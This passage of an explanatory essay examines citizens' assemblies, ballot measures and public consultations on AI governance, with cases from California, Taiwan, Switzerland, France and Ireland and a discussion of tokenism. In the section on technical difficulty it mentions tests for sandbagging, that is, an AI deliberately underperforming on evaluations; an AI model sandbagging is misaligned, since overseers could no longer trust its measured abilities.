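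Voters can also be asked about AI itself, but a statewide campaign costs far more than a local one. In California, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two agreed on a joint measure that needed 874,641 signatures, CalMatters (2026) reported. It would have required independent audits. But before any voter saw it, OpenAI, which the measure would regulate, had helped remove two of the original measure's toughest parts. These were a ban on letting minors use chatbots capable of erotic conversation and, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026), families' right to sue.

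### Technical difficulty

Few citizens can judge whether a test for sandbagging works, and the consultations offer limited evidence that a short course helps. In Taiwan, participants answered an average of 4.0 questions correctly after the discussion, up from 3.5 before.

Participants' opinions changed more than their scores. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56%. Perhaps participants learned that disclosure could help scammers evade detection, or perhaps the briefing materials or experts favored the platforms. The ministry's report does not mention a comparison group that answered the survey twice without taking part, so it cannot show which part of the process changed people's minds.

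Many important questions about AI are not technical. Engineers can measure how often a hospital's software misses an allergy, but they have no special authority on how many misses are acceptable in return for giving doctors more time with patients. A panel of citizens could answer that if it had reliable error rates. Citizens would be poorly placed to check them themselves, which is one reason to have audits first.

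### National panels on global products

Claude has users around the world, but only Americans voted on the experimental constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample cannot represent everyone language models affect. A Swiss panel has even less influence over a company in San Francisco.

A national panel can have more effect if its government controls access to a market. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that Taiwan's law covers Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging company LINE. The law also requires foreign platforms without a local office to appoint a representative. In May 2025 the government announced the first fine, NT$1 million (about $33,000), against Meta for failing to disclose information about advertisers, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The sum is trivial for Meta, but the ministry could fine the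 company again if it did not correct the advertisements.

This works for rules about what a company does inside a country, but a country cannot as easily control how a developer trains a model abroad. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, has proposed five kinds of global citizens' assembly on AI, including panels that would review international AI summits and scientific reports. Such an assembly would represent more of the people affected, but no world government exists to turn its advice into law.

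### Approval for decisions already made

Critics have long argued that public consultation can make a decision look democratic without giving participants power over it. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation on a ladder and put consultation in the middle, among what she called degrees of tokenism, because officials could listen and then do as they liked. By that standard, Anthropic's experiment and the Swiss assembly were token exercises, unlike the vote in Trenton.

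Taiwan's timetable partly supports the critics. A complex bill is rarely written in 47 days, so officials probably began work on it before the assembly met. The ministry also describes the participants' views as a basis for the "legitimacy" of government policy. Huang and colleagues saw the same danger in their own project, and wrote that they did not take lightly the possibility of invoking democratic legitimacy to justify a model's principles.

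The French government promised its citizens' climate convention too much. President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on the convention's proposals "without filter," then rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

Defenders of citizens' assemblies can point to Ireland, where an assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, a subject that politicians had avoided for decades. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted recommended allowing abortion whatever the reason. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's recommendations went further than many politicians had expected, so it was not merely approving a plan the government already had.

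Defenders of Taiwan's assembly can reasonably argue that even if officials had already drafted the bill, evidence that a varied group of citizens supported fines and labels could have helped them resist lobbying by the platforms. Nobody can confirm this without knowing what the bill contained before March 23. If the ministry had published its draft before the assembly, outsiders could have seen what changed afterward.

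In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the assembly goes ahead, the government could publish its existing AI plans beforehand and promise a written answer to every recommendation, with reasons for each one it rejects. The government would still make the final decisions, but citizens could see whether it had taken their recommendations into account.
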